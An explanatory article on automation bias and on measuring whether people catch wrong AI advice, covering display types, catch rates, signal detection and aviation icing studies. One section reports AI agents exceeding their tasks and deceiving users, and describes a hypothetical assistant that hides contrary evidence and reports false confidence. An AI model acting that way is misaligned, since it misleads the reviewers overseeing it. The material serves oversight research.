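# How the Form of AI Advice Affects Whether People Catch Bad Recommendations

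## The kinds of AI advice and how people miss its errors

An AI system that gives advice leaves the decision to a person. A radiologist accepts or rejects the software's marking of a tumour, and a programmer accepts or rejects a suggested change to the code. The form of the advice is whatever the system shows on the screen, which can range from an instruction to a page of sources with no conclusion. Psychologists and engineers have studied such displays for decades, first in the automated aids used in cockpits and control rooms and lately in language models, the systems behind chatbots. Much of their work examines how often people notice that the advice is wrong, and what in the display helps or hinders them.

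### One sentence, several displays

In fact-checking, for example, a company may pay people to rate single sentences from its chatbot's answers as accurate or inaccurate, to learn how often the chatbot gets facts wrong. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, set up this task with 1,918 sentences from Google's Gemini. They also built an AI assistant that searches the web, picks out quotations, reasons about each claim and then gives a verdict.

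Suppose a rater is given the sentence "The Forth Bridge in Scotland opened in 1882". The sentence is wrong because work on the bridge began in 1882, but it opened in 1890. The assistant finds the year 1882 in an article, matches it to the wrong event, and rates the sentence "accurate". The rater could see this faulty analysis in any of the following displays.

| Display | What the rater sees |
|---|---|
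| Recommendation | "Mark this sentence Accurate." |
| Descriptive flag | "The year in this sentence matches a source." |
| Shortlist | "1. Accurate. 2. Disputed." |
| Evidence-only display | Two quotations from websites, one on the start of work in 1882 and one on the opening in 1890 |
| Recommendation with a confidence figure | "Mark this sentence Accurate. Confidence: high (90%)." |
| Recommendation with an explanation | "Mark this sentence Accurate, because an article on the bridge gives the year 1882." |
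| Recommendation with an alert | A message that pops up when the rater clicks Inaccurate: "The assistant rated this sentence Accurate. Change your rating?" |

A recommendation names the action or answer the person should choose. A descriptive flag states a fact or a risk about the case but names no action, so the rater still has to decide how much weight to give a matching year. A shortlist shows several candidate answers, ranked or unranked. In this example, the right answer is not on it. An evidence-only display shows the evidence without the AI's verdict or reasoning. Here, that evidence is enough for the rater to see the mistake, provided she reads both quotations.

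Designers can add the remaining three elements to most of these forms. A confidence figure is an estimate of how likely the AI is to be right. Jain and colleagues calculated theirs by running the assistant 50 times on each sentence and taking the share of valid runs that gave the most common verdict. An explanation gives reasons. An alert is an unrequested message that interrupts the user, and it can contain a recommendation or only a flag.

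The boundaries between these kinds of advice are not sharp. A red flag beside the "submit" button probably works much like a recommendation, whatever its wording. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), on decision support in medical emergencies, uses a coarser division. Recommendation-driven support aims to solve the problem for the user, while information-driven support helps the user pull information together and weigh hypotheses.

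### Four stages of a decision

Engineers have an older way of sorting displays, based on how much of the person's work the machine takes over. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided that work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying it out. A machine can take over a little or a lot of each stage.

The evidence-only display belongs mainly to the first stage, though picking two quotations out of a page of search results already involves some analysis. The descriptive flag and most alerts belong to the second stage, analysis. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) places a bare alarm low in that stage and an alarm that names the specific fault higher up. An alarm that also advises a response, like the pop-up in the table, belongs to the third stage. Recommendations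 and shortlists belong there too, with shortlists at a lower level because the person still has to pick.

Confidence figures and explanations are not a separate stage. They describe the machine's analysis, but when shown next to a verdict they also serve as reasons to accept it. The fourth stage begins when the system files the rating itself, perhaps after the rater has clicked to approve it. AI agents that ask permission before running a command are at the boundary between the third and fourth stages.

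Manzey and colleagues built a set of aids that closely follows the stages. Their 56 engineering students supervised a space capsule's simulated life-support system, which occasionally broke down. One aid only diagnosed the fault. Another also listed the actions to take, and the most automated one carried out the actions once the student confirmed the plan. Another group of students had no aid. Designs like this let researchers study at which stage wrong advice does the most damage. A 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch and colleagues found that the critical step lies between analysing the situation and selecting the action.

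### Automation bias and complacency

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. Complacency is the related tendency to check an automated process too little when assigned to monitor it, usually because it has worked so far. Researchers first used "complacency" for monitoring tasks and "automation bias" for decision aids. The two overlap heavily, since a rater who approves verdicts without opening the sources behaves much like an operator who has stopped looking at the gauges.

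Both produce errors of omission and errors of commission. In an omission error, the person misses a problem because the machine did not report it. In a commission error, the person follows wrong advice, either without checking it or despite evidence against it. The rater who marks the Forth Bridge sentence accurate on the assistant's recommendation makes a commission error. Suppose the sentence had also credited the bridge to Thomas Bouch, whose own design for the crossing was abandoned after his Tay Bridge collapsed in 1879. If the assistant's list of claims to check covers only the date, the rater may never think about the designer, and so make an omission error.

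Linda Skitka measured both kinds of error in *Automation*, a report to NASA from the late 1990s. Eighty undergraduates used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched a map and a set of gauges. They also had to press the right button whenever a gauge went into the red or their aircraft passed a marked point. Half had an aid that announced these events and indicated which button to press. Skitka told this half that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

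Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students who had never had an aid missed 0.18. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives; one student followed none of them, and 23% followed all six. These students did not overrate the aid. It was right 94% of the time, and their average guess was about 82%. Knowing that a machine makes mistakes, and even overestimating how many, was evidently not enough to make people check the gauge.

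*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, found little evidence that experience protects people from complacency or automation bias. Complacency occurred in both experts and novices when they had several tasks at once and manual work competed with the automated task for their attention. Simple practice did not overcome it. Automation bias also affected both groups, whether people worked alone or in teams, and neither training nor instructions prevented it.

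Other work qualifies the findings on workload and training. A 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited in *Confirmation bias* (2025), found that mental load makes automation bias worse but that the bias also occurs when people have only one task. A rater with a single queue of sentences is therefore still at risk. The kind of training also seems to matter. In earlier experiments that Manzey and colleagues describe, participants who had never seen the aid fail were the most inclined to accept its diagnoses unchecked, perhaps because practice with an aid that always works teaches people to stop checking.

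Manzey and colleagues distinguish three causes of commission errors, and a designer needs to know which one is at work. People may not check the advice fully, or at all. They may check it, find the contradiction, and decide that the machine must be right. Or they may look at the contradicting information without taking it in. In the earlier experiments, between 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis, and most of those had not verified it properly. A display that makes checking quicker should help people who don't verify properly, but it will do less for the rater who reads "opened in 1890" and still accepts the verdict.

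The problem persists with language models. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), 2,784 people reviewed labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when the correction took extra effort, and people with a favourable attitude to AI made fewer corrections. Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than demographic factors did. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the research by more than 100 experts, concludes that evidence of automation bias in work with generative AI has accumulated, and that the size of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for their decisions.

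### Mistaken and misaligned advice

In the Forth Bridge example, the assistant's advice is merely mistaken, because it got a date wrong. Advice is misaligned when its errors follow from a goal that the person does not share. If training had rewarded the assistant whenever the chatbot came out well, the assistant might pick the quotation about 1882, drop the one about 1890, and report high confidence. The rater would see the same recommendation, word for word, in both cases.

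In the Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) distinguish misalignment from mistakes by what the AI system knows. They call a system misaligned when it knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent, and they call the harm a mistake when the system did not know that its output would lead to it. One of their examples of misalignment is an AI that gives confident answers that stand up to human scrutiny, although it knows they are incorrect. They define "know" very broadly, so that a bias picked up in training counts, and they say one case can belong to both categories. Sycophancy, the habit of giving answers that fit the user's stated preferences instead of the facts, seems to be one such case.

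Honest mistakes tend to cluster where the system is weak, and the system can often warn reviewers about those areas. Jain and colleagues' assistant was right on 87.7% of all sentences but on only 60.5% of the 280 where its confidence was lowest, so low confidence was a useful warning. Misaligned errors can also occur elsewhere, including in places reviewers seldom check, and can come with high confidence and well-chosen quotations. In that case, any part of the display that the AI itself produces may help mislead the reviewer.

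Reviewers of AI output have to watch for both mistakes and deception. Language models still present false information as fact, and there are now documented cases of deception. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, keeps a catalogue called *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. In 2026 it listed 44 cases in which AI agents took steps clearly against their users' intentions. In 25 of them the agent both went beyond its task and acted deceptively, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. The catalogue doesn't show how common such behaviour is, because METR picked 18 of the cases from its own tests as the most interesting and took most of the others from what AI companies had chosen to publish. None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case. But a person who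 reads only the agent's closing message, such as "all tests pass", cannot tell whether a false statement in it is a mistake or deliberate.

### The price of persuasion

More persuasive advice helps people when the AI is right and harms them when it is wrong. Skitka's figures give a rough estimate of both effects. On the 88 events where the aid worked, students with the aid responded correctly 83.0 times and students without it 71.9 times, a gain of about 13 percentage points. On the 12 events where it failed, the totals imply about 5.6 correct responses with the aid and 11.8 without, a loss of about 52 points. Because the aid usually worked, students with it still gave more correct responses overall, 88.7 out of 100 compared with 83.7. If *w* is the share of events on which the aid fails, gain and loss cancel when 13 × (1 − *w*) = 52 × *w*, which puts *w* at 20%. If the aid failed more often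 than that, these students would have done better without it. This calculation assumes that people would trust a worse aid just as much and that every error does equal harm. The second assumption is a poor one for a misaligned adviser, whose errors may occur where they do the most harm.

Making the advice less persuasive can also lead people to ignore good advice. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) distinguished the misuse of automation, or over-reliance on it, from disuse, the neglect of automation that would have helped. They named false alarms as a common cause of disuse.

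In the fact-checking experiment, the AI assistant was wrong more often than Skitka's aid, giving the wrong verdict on about four in ten of the 280 hard sentences. Displays with both its reasoning and its verdicts helped raters most when it was right, with raters judging 84% to 86% of those sentences correctly, compared with 71% unaided. The same displays did the most harm when it was wrong, and overall they left raters no more accurate than working unaided.

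## How to measure whether people catch bad advice

In the fact-checking experiment, Jain and colleagues scored the sentences the assistant got right separately from those it got wrong, which let them see that help and harm cancelled out. Much research on advice lacks this separation and measures how far people follow an adviser, but not whether they notice the adviser's mistakes.

### Estimate, advice, revised estimate

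Psychologists usually study advice with a judge-advisor experiment. The participant, or judge, first estimates a quantity, such as the distance between two cities. The judge then sees an estimate from an adviser, who may be an expert, another participant or an algorithm, and gives a revised estimate. From these three numbers the experimenter calculates the weight of advice, which is how far the judge has moved toward the advice, as a fraction of the distance:

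weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a judge first guesses 100 kilometres, sees advice of 160, and settles on 118. The judge moved 18 of the 60 kilometres towards the advice, so the weight is 18/60, or 0.3. A judge who ignored the advice would score 0, one who split the difference 0.5, and one who adopted the advice 1. The weight is undefined when the first guess equals the advice, because the denominator is zero. When the two nearly match, a small revision can produce a very large weight, so researchers usually cap extreme values.

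People typically give advice a weight of about 0.3. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. Judges moved 32% of the way toward the advice when the description of the adviser suggested poor advice, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested good advice. The judges' age, gender and culture made no difference. Psychologists call this reluctance to move toward advice egocentric discounting and generally regard it as a mistake, because the average of two independent and equally good estimates is usually more accurate than either one. *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* attributes it to people's confidence in their own first answer combined with low trust in the advice.

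Whether people discount AI advice more or less than human advice depends on the task. Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (*Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, 2022) asked more than 1,100 online workers to choose between two answers on a sliding scale, such as which of two cities a photograph showed. The advice was the average answer of about 50 earlier participants. Some workers saw it beside a picture of a computer and others beside a picture of a person, so only the label differed.

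| Task | Changed their answer, "AI" advice | Changed their answer, "human" advice |
|---|---|---|
| Period of a painting | 52.3% | 46.0% |
| City in a photograph | 54.5% | 48.2% |
| A person's income bracket | 47.5% | 41.8% |
| Sarcasm in a comment | 34.0% | 39.8% |

Sarcasm was also the only task at which the workers expected an average person to beat an AI. Workers who changed their answers gave the advice about the same weight under either label. Vodrahalli and colleagues concluded that people take advice in two steps, first deciding whether to use it and then how much to change their answer. Beliefs about the adviser mainly affected the first step. In a smaller test with 37 dermatologists judging skin lesions, the label did not affect either step.

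*Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers* (Fu and Hanaki, 2024) applied the same two-step model to advice from a chatbot. In the experiment, 87 students in Osaka estimated what percentage of each of 30 news articles was written by a human rather than by GPT-2, an early language model. The students gave more weight to estimates from GPT-4 than to those of fellow students. The two steps appeared again, but here the source of the advice affected both whether students used it and how far they moved toward it. When the advice was far from their first answer, students were more likely to use it but moved a smaller fraction of the way toward it. Their final accuracy depended mostly on the quality of each piece of advice and hardly on its source.

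### Why an average weight does not show detection

An average weight can mislead if people decide in two steps. An average of 0.3 across ten judges could mean that each moved 30% of the way toward the advice, or that seven ignored it and three adopted it completely. In the second case, if the advice was wrong, those three would have accepted the error in full. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* recounts that Soll and Larrick raised this problem with reported averages.

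A chart of each judge's average weight on advice would separate those two cases, but it would not show whether anyone had noticed an error. Suppose an adviser is right nine times in ten. One group moves 30% of the way toward every piece of advice. Another moves a third of the way toward right advice and ignores wrong advice. The second group's average is 0.9 × 1/3 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.3, the same as the first group's, even though the second group caught every error and the first caught none.

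Several other common measures share this weakness. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments meant to measure whether people rely on AI appropriately. Eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often they switched to its answer, but neither figure depends on whether the AI was right. Sixteen reported plain accuracy, which mixes the AI's skill with the person's. Most of the 22 also used questionnaires, on trust among other things, but people can report high trust in a system simply because it tends to agree with them.

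### Catch rate and false override rate

Measuring whether people catch bad advice starts with separating the cases where the recommendation was right from those where it was wrong. The catch rate is the share of wrong recommendations that people reject, and the false override rate is the share of correct recommendations that they reject. Neither rate is very informative alone, because a reviewer can reach a catch rate of 100% by rejecting every recommendation or a false override rate of zero by accepting every one.

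In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) had 131 people sort images with advice from a simulated AI. Some judged whether pictures were photographs or AI-generated, and others assigned geometric shapes to one of two types. Overall, participants rejected 54.8% of the wrong advice and 14.5% of the right advice, so they could evidently tell the two apart to some degree, but they still accepted nearly half of the wrong advice.

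Separating responses to right and wrong advice can reverse the reading of a result. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the overall share of appropriate responses by two to four percentage points. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gain came from people accepting more of the right advice, which is useful but isn't evidence that they got better at spotting errors.

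### What a first answer adds

A person who rejects advice may simply be keeping an opinion she already held, without having examined the advice, and one who accepts it may have reached the same answer alone. In 2023 Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures that address this problem by using the person's first answer. The measures include only cases where either that answer or the AI's advice was right and the other was wrong.

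| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct reliance on the AI |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance |

Relative AI reliance measures how often people end up with the right answer when their first answer was wrong and the AI's advice was right. Relative self-reliance measures how often people stick with the right answer when their first answer was right and the advice was wrong. Both are proportions, and a perfect judge of advice would score 1 on each.

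*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) calculated equivalent figures from ten existing datasets, with more than 41,000 decisions on subjects from skin cancer to deepfakes. The AI was right 77% of the time. When it wrongly contradicted people who were right, they kept their answer in 80% of cases, but when it rightly contradicted people who were wrong, they changed their answer in only 34%. The 80% figure is therefore weak evidence that people detected bad advice, because they mostly kept their answers whether or not the AI was right.

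An experiment with a biased AI shows even more clearly why both measures are necessary. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) built two versions of a tool that diagnoses a cold, influenza or dengue from symptoms. They trained one on equal numbers of cases of each disease and the other mostly on dengue cases, so that it diagnosed dengue too often. Forty-six people used both, giving a diagnosis before and after seeing the tool's. Relative self-reliance was higher with the biased tool. When the advice was wrong, people kept 75% of their right answers, compared with 58% with the balanced tool. On that measure alone, the biased tool would look safer. But relative AI reliance was much lower. When the advice was right, people corrected only 12% of their wrong answers with the biased tool, compared with 55% with the balanced one. Von Felten and colleagues suggest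 that some participants detected the bias and stopped following the tool's advice altogether.

Changing a display can also improve one measure while worsening another. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), example-based explanations raised relative AI reliance and lowered relative self-reliance. Reporting only one of the two would have made the explanations look like a clear success or a clear failure, depending on which was reported.

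Schemmer's scheme leaves out cases where a person catches an error she shared with the AI, and these matter to a designer. Suppose a fact-checker already believes that the Forth Bridge opened in 1882, and the AI gives the same date. She then reads the quotation about 1890 and changes her mind. The display has helped her catch the error, but relative self-reliance excludes the case because her first answer was wrong. A trial that collects first answers should therefore also report the catch rate, which includes such cases.

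### Discrimination and bias

Two rates are hard to compare across displays because a display may raise both. Signal detection theory, which researchers developed in the 1950s for people watching radar screens, converts them into one number for how well people tell good advice from bad and another for how inclined they are to accept or reject advice in general. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed using it for people who oversee AI, with the system's faulty outputs as the signal.

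Signal detection theory assumes that each recommendation arouses some amount of suspicion in the reviewer. Wrong recommendations arouse more on average, but the amounts vary for both right and wrong recommendations, forming two overlapping bell curves. The reviewer rejects a recommendation when her suspicion exceeds a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. Response bias, written *c*, is how far the threshold lies from the midpoint between those centres.

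Both come from the two rates by way of the function *z*, which converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. A proportion of 50% gives 0, 84% gives about 1 and 16% gives about −1. Then:

d′ = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(false override rate)

*c* = −½ × [*z*(catch rate) + *z*(false override rate)]

A d′ of 0 means the reviewer rejects right and wrong advice equally often. A positive *c* means she leans toward accepting advice, and a negative *c* means she leans toward rejecting it. Some researchers, including Berger and colleagues, instead count accepting right advice as the hit. That leaves d′ unchanged but reverses the sign of *c*, so anyone comparing studies has to check which convention each study uses.

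The formulas measure how well people tell wrong advice from right (d′) separately from their overall tendency to accept or reject advice (*c*). In the pooled figures from Berger and colleagues, when people initially disagreed with the AI, they rejected 80% of its wrong advice and 66% of its right advice, which gives a d′ of only about 0.4 and a *c* of about −0.6. The corresponding rates in Peters and Scharlau, 54.8% and 14.5%, give a d′ of about 1.2 and a *c* of about 0.5. Their participants caught much less of the wrong advice but were better at telling it from right advice, although the comparison is rough because their figures also include cases where people agreed with the AI from the start.

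### Two displays with the same accuracy

Suppose a company tests two displays on 1,000 sentences that are either accurate or inaccurate. The AI's recommendation is right on 900 and wrong on 100. Reviewers using display A have a catch rate of 60% and a false override rate of 10%. With display B, the rates are 20% and 5.6%. Since there are only two answers, rejecting a wrong recommendation always gives the right answer.

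| | Display A | Display B | Accept everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations rejected, out of 100 | 60 | 20 | 0 |
| Correct recommendations rejected, out of 900 | 90 | 50 | 0 |
| Right final answers, out of 1,000 | 870 | 870 | 900 |
| d′ | 1.5 | 0.75 | – |
| *c* | 0.5 | 1.2 | – |

For display A, d′ is 0.25 − (−1.28), or about 1.5. For display B, it is −0.84 − (−1.59), or 0.75. Both teams were 87% accurate, so accuracy alone would show no difference between them, but the reviewers with display A caught three times as many errors and were twice as good at telling right advice from wrong.

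Judged by accuracy, both teams also look useless, because the company would score higher, at 90%, if it dismissed its reviewers and accepted every recommendation. Right recommendations outnumber wrong ones by nine to one, so even a small false override rate turns many right answers into wrong ones. At these rates, reviewing with display A improves accuracy only if the AI is wrong in more than about 14% of cases, and with display B only above about 22%. A better AI therefore makes human review look worse on this measure, even if the few remaining errors are serious.

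Pushing reviewers to be more accurate would not solve the problem. If display A's reviewers kept the same d′ but chose the threshold that gives the highest accuracy, the theory predicts they would score about 91%. They would do this by rejecting very few recommendations, so they would catch only about 25 of the 100 errors.

The company needs to decide how bad a missed error is compared with a false override. If a missed error counts *k* times as much, the weighted total is 100*k* for accepting everything, 40*k* + 90 for display A and 80*k* + 50 for display B. Display A has a lower total than accepting everything once *k* exceeds 1.5, and display B does once *k* exceeds 2.5. If a missed error is ten times as bad, the totals are 1,000 for accepting everything, 490 for display A and 850 for display B. Nobody may know *k* precisely, but a company that judges its display on accuracy is treating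 the two errors as equally bad, which sets *k* at 1.

### Displays with nothing to reject, and tasks with many answers

An evidence-only display contains no recommendation, so strictly speaking it has no catch rate. But the AI has usually still reached a verdict, which the experimenter can record without showing it. The experimenter can then calculate how often people judged correctly when the hidden verdict was wrong. In a two-answer task, this rate is directly comparable with the catch rate of a display that shows the verdict. The experimenter can also use it to detect evidence that misleads people even without a verdict. For example, if the search finds only pages about 1882, people may do worse with the quotations than with no help.

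Another solution is to calculate d′ and *c* for the task itself. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, did this with 290 people who looked at sets of 16 words and judged whether a given theme was present. A hit meant recognising a theme that was present, whatever the AI had said. One group worked alone. Three groups saw recommendations from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time, some with added explanations or tools, and one group could explore evidence without any recommendation. Neither accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups. But *c* was lower by 0.19 to 0.34 in the three groups with recommendations, which means these people needed less evidence to say a theme was present.

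In the group without recommendations, the estimate of *c* was 0.09 lower than for people working alone. This difference was not significant, but it was about half the shift for a plain recommendation, so the contrast between the two groups is weaker than the significance results suggest. Measuring *c* detects a change in people's standard of evidence that accuracy would miss, and it works for every display in the trial.

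Peters and Scharlau combined this approach with the split by correctness, calculating each person's d′ on images without advice, with right advice and with wrong advice. The average was 0.95 without advice, 2.46 with right advice and 0.28 with wrong advice. If people relied on the AI only when it was right, d′ would rise with right advice and stay at 0.95 with wrong advice, so the drop to 0.28 directly measures the harm done by wrong advice.

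In tasks with more than two possible answers, people can reject a wrong recommendation and still choose a wrong answer. A user of the disease tool who rightly rejects "dengue" still has to choose between a cold and influenza. Suppose reviewers reject 60 of 100 wrong recommendations and replace 35 of those 60 with the right answer. The catch rate is 60%, but only 35% of the errors are corrected, and the other 25 rejected recommendations are replaced with different wrong answers. A trial should report both percentages. Which one matters more depends on what happens after a rejection. If a rejected diagnosis goes to a specialist, or a rejected command does not run, catching the error may be enough to prevent harm.

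It is even harder to measure whether people catch errors in open-ended output. Raees and Papangelis point out that researchers have mostly tested these measures on tasks with a fixed right answer, where people either accept or reject the AI's advice. A summary or a computer program can be partly right, and people may edit it instead of rejecting it. One practical approach is to insert a specific error, such as a wrong dose in a summary of a patient's record, and note whether the reviewer marks or corrects that error.

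### Designing the trial

A catch rate should be compared with how often people get the same cases right without AI help. Suppose reviewers reject 60% of wrong recommendations. If unaided people get 85% of those cases right, the advice is doing considerable harm, but if they get only 40% right, the display is helping even though the AI's recommendation is wrong. An average over all cases is not a suitable baseline, because the cases an AI gets wrong are often hard for people too. Berger and colleagues found this when they simulated a hybrid confirmation tree, in which a second person settles disagreements between a first person and the AI. In disagreements where the AI was wrong, the second person, working without advice, sided against it only 47% of the time.

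Researchers can get a baseline in several ways. Peters and Scharlau's participants sorted the same images without advice in an earlier session, at least a day before. This accounts for differences in skill, though some people may remember the images. A separate group without AI avoids that problem but requires more participants. The easiest method is to ask for a first answer just before showing the advice, and 20 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review used a similar procedure. However, people then commit to an answer before they see the AI's advice. If the real product will show its recommendation straight away, the trial should do the same and take its baseline from a separate group.

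The trial also needs enough wrong advice. Real errors may be rare, and often nobody knows which recommendations are wrong, so experimenters deliberately add some errors, called seeded errors. Mistakes the system has actually made work best, because invented ones may be too obvious. In a live system, somebody must also make sure that a seeded error never takes effect if it is missed.

The rate of seeded errors matters as much as their content. Von Felten and colleagues showed each participant 30 right and 30 wrong diagnoses from each version of their tool. This gave them plenty of wrong advice to analyse and made the two versions equally accurate in the study. But the versions had been right on 82% and 73% of the test cases, so participants saw much worse advice than either would normally give. People who see errors in half the cases have good reason to check everything, or to ignore the AI.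 Their catch rate may be a poor guide to how often reviewers catch errors when only one case in twenty is wrong.

Peters and Scharlau kept their AI's error rate closer to that of ordinary use for most of their experiment. About 10% of its advice was wrong at first, and this rose in steps to 25%, 40% and 55% before returning to 10%. People did worse on the images while the error rate was higher, then recovered only to their earlier level, so seeing many errors had not made them better at handling the AI.

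Realistic error rates make trials large. To compare two catch rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, the usual formula for the number of wrong recommendations in each group is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For catch rates of 60% and 40%, *n* is 7.84 × 0.48 / 0.04, or about 94 wrong recommendations per group. Each group has to judge about 940 cases to see that many if one recommendation in ten is wrong, or about 1,880 if one in twenty is. Smaller differences require far more wrong recommendations, with about 384 per group needed to tell 60% from 50%. Telling display A from display B, with catch rates of 60% and 20%, takes only about 20.

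These figures assume that every judgement is independent, which is false when one person makes many of them. Some of Skitka's students followed every wrong instruction and one followed none, so a person's response to one error was a good predictor of their response to the next. The standard correction multiplies *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the number of wrong recommendations each person sees and *r* is the correlation between one person's responses. With ten errors per person and a correlation of 0.2, the multiplier is 2.8. The trial then needs about 263 wrong recommendations per group, or 27 people instead of 10. Recruiting more people generally helps more than giving each person more cases.

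Small numbers of errors also make d′ hard to calculate. A reviewer who sees five errors and catches all of them has a catch rate of 100%, for which *z* is infinite. Peters and Scharlau dealt with this by adding 0.5 to each count and by estimating everyone's scores together in one statistical model, so that the group's results made the individual estimates more stable.

The choice of participants limits what a trial can establish. Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed relied on lay people, mostly online workers, and about a third used a simulated AI. Few followed people as they got used to a system. A company that plans to have nurses or programmers use a display every day would do better to test it on them, and to repeat the test, again with seeded errors, some months after launch.

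## Recommending an action or describing the situation

Aviation engineers distinguish command displays, which recommend an action, from status displays, which only describe the situation, much like a descriptive flag. When ice builds up on an aircraft, for example, a command display shows the pilot how to respond, while a status display shows where the ice is.

Command displays tell the pilot what to do, which saves time. The argument for status displays, which only describe the situation, is that pilots who still have to choose the action must think about the situation and may notice an inconsistency.

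### Pilots with a faulty ice detector

Ice can build up on an aircraft's wing or on its tailplane, the small horizontal surface at the back. Ice in either place can cause a stall, but the two kinds of stall call for nearly opposite responses, and pilots often cannot see the tailplane. *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) describes a simulator experiment on this problem by Sarter and Schroeder. Twenty-seven commercial pilots each flew 20 landing approaches, eight with ice on the wing, eight with ice on the tailplane and four with none. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display and nine had a command display. Both displays were right 70% of the time.

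Pilots without an aid stalled 30% of the time. With an aid, they stalled 18% of the time when its information was right and 89% of the time when it was wrong. The rates with an aid combine both displays. Wrong information hurt performance more on the command display than on the status display, and more when the pilots did not know the type of icing well. But pilots with a wrong status display also did worse than pilots with no aid.

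That last result limits what a designer can expect from describing the situation. If a status display shows ice on the wing when it is really on the tailplane, a pilot can reason correctly from that information and still choose the wrong response. The display does leave her one more step in which to notice the mismatch, which may be why it did less harm.

The stall rates also give a break-even point, like the one for Skitka's aid. Right information cut stalls by 12 percentage points and wrong information raised them by 59, so the two effects cancel when about 17% of the information is wrong. In the experiment 30% was wrong, which gives an expected stall rate of about 39%, compared with 30% for unaided pilots. This estimate is as rough as the one for Skitka's aid, and the groups were small.

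Bragg and colleagues suggested that a command may be preferable to a status display when a pilot has to react at once, as in a stall, even if the command will sometimes be wrong. A status display suits cases where the pilot has more time or where a wrong action would have serious consequences. Sarter's laboratory later tested whether showing the system's confidence would also help.

### What the meta-analysis counted as a failure

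The 2014 meta-analysis pooled 18 experiments and placed the critical step between analysing a situation and selecting an action. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. The degree is higher when automation takes over a later stage of the work, or more of one stage. Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment, giving tied ranks when a difference was not statistically significant. They then used Kendall's tau to measure how well the rankings matched. Tau is +1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

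| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it stops working | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

Situation awareness means knowing what state the system is in and what it is likely to do next. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, 2020), which shares three of the meta-analysis's four authors, calls the overall pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

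Six of the 18 experiments compared an aid that only analysed information with one that also selected actions. Across those six, the correlation with performance rose to +0.68 while the automation worked and fell to −0.90 after it broke down. The −0.90 comes from only two experiments, because the other four didn't measure performance after a breakdown. The same three researchers ran both, with students as participants. One of the two was the life-support experiment by Manzey and colleagues.

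A more basic problem for anyone designing an advice display is that performance "after it stops" means taking over by hand when the automation has broken down completely, which differs from spotting wrong advice. A pilot whose autopilot disconnects has to remember how to fly, whereas a pilot shown a wrong instruction first has to realise that it is wrong, and the display may give her no reason to suspect it.

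The meta-analysis did include errors such as following wrong advice, but it counted them as signs of poor situation awareness, along with questionnaires and other tests. Five of the 11 experiments found less awareness with more automation, four found no difference and two found more awareness. The icing experiment directly compared wrong commands with wrong status reports, but the meta-analysis used it only as evidence on performance while the automation works. The case for describing the situation instead of recommending an action therefore rests less on the pooled correlations than the literature sometimes implies, and more on a few direct comparisons.

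### Whether the pattern holds for experts

Jamieson and Skraaning object in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that the pooled experiments mostly gave students simple tasks in a laboratory. Only four of the 18 experiments tested anyone other than students, and one of those four gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. Jamieson and Skraaning saw little sign of the lumberjack effect in these four experiments. However, only one of them, which tested air traffic controllers, measured performance after the automation stopped, so the four provide little evidence against the effect.

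In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019), Jamieson and Skraaning then tested experts, having licensed crews carry out procedures in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator with different amounts of help from a computer. Situation awareness was better with more automation, and the expected loss of performance under failure did not appear.

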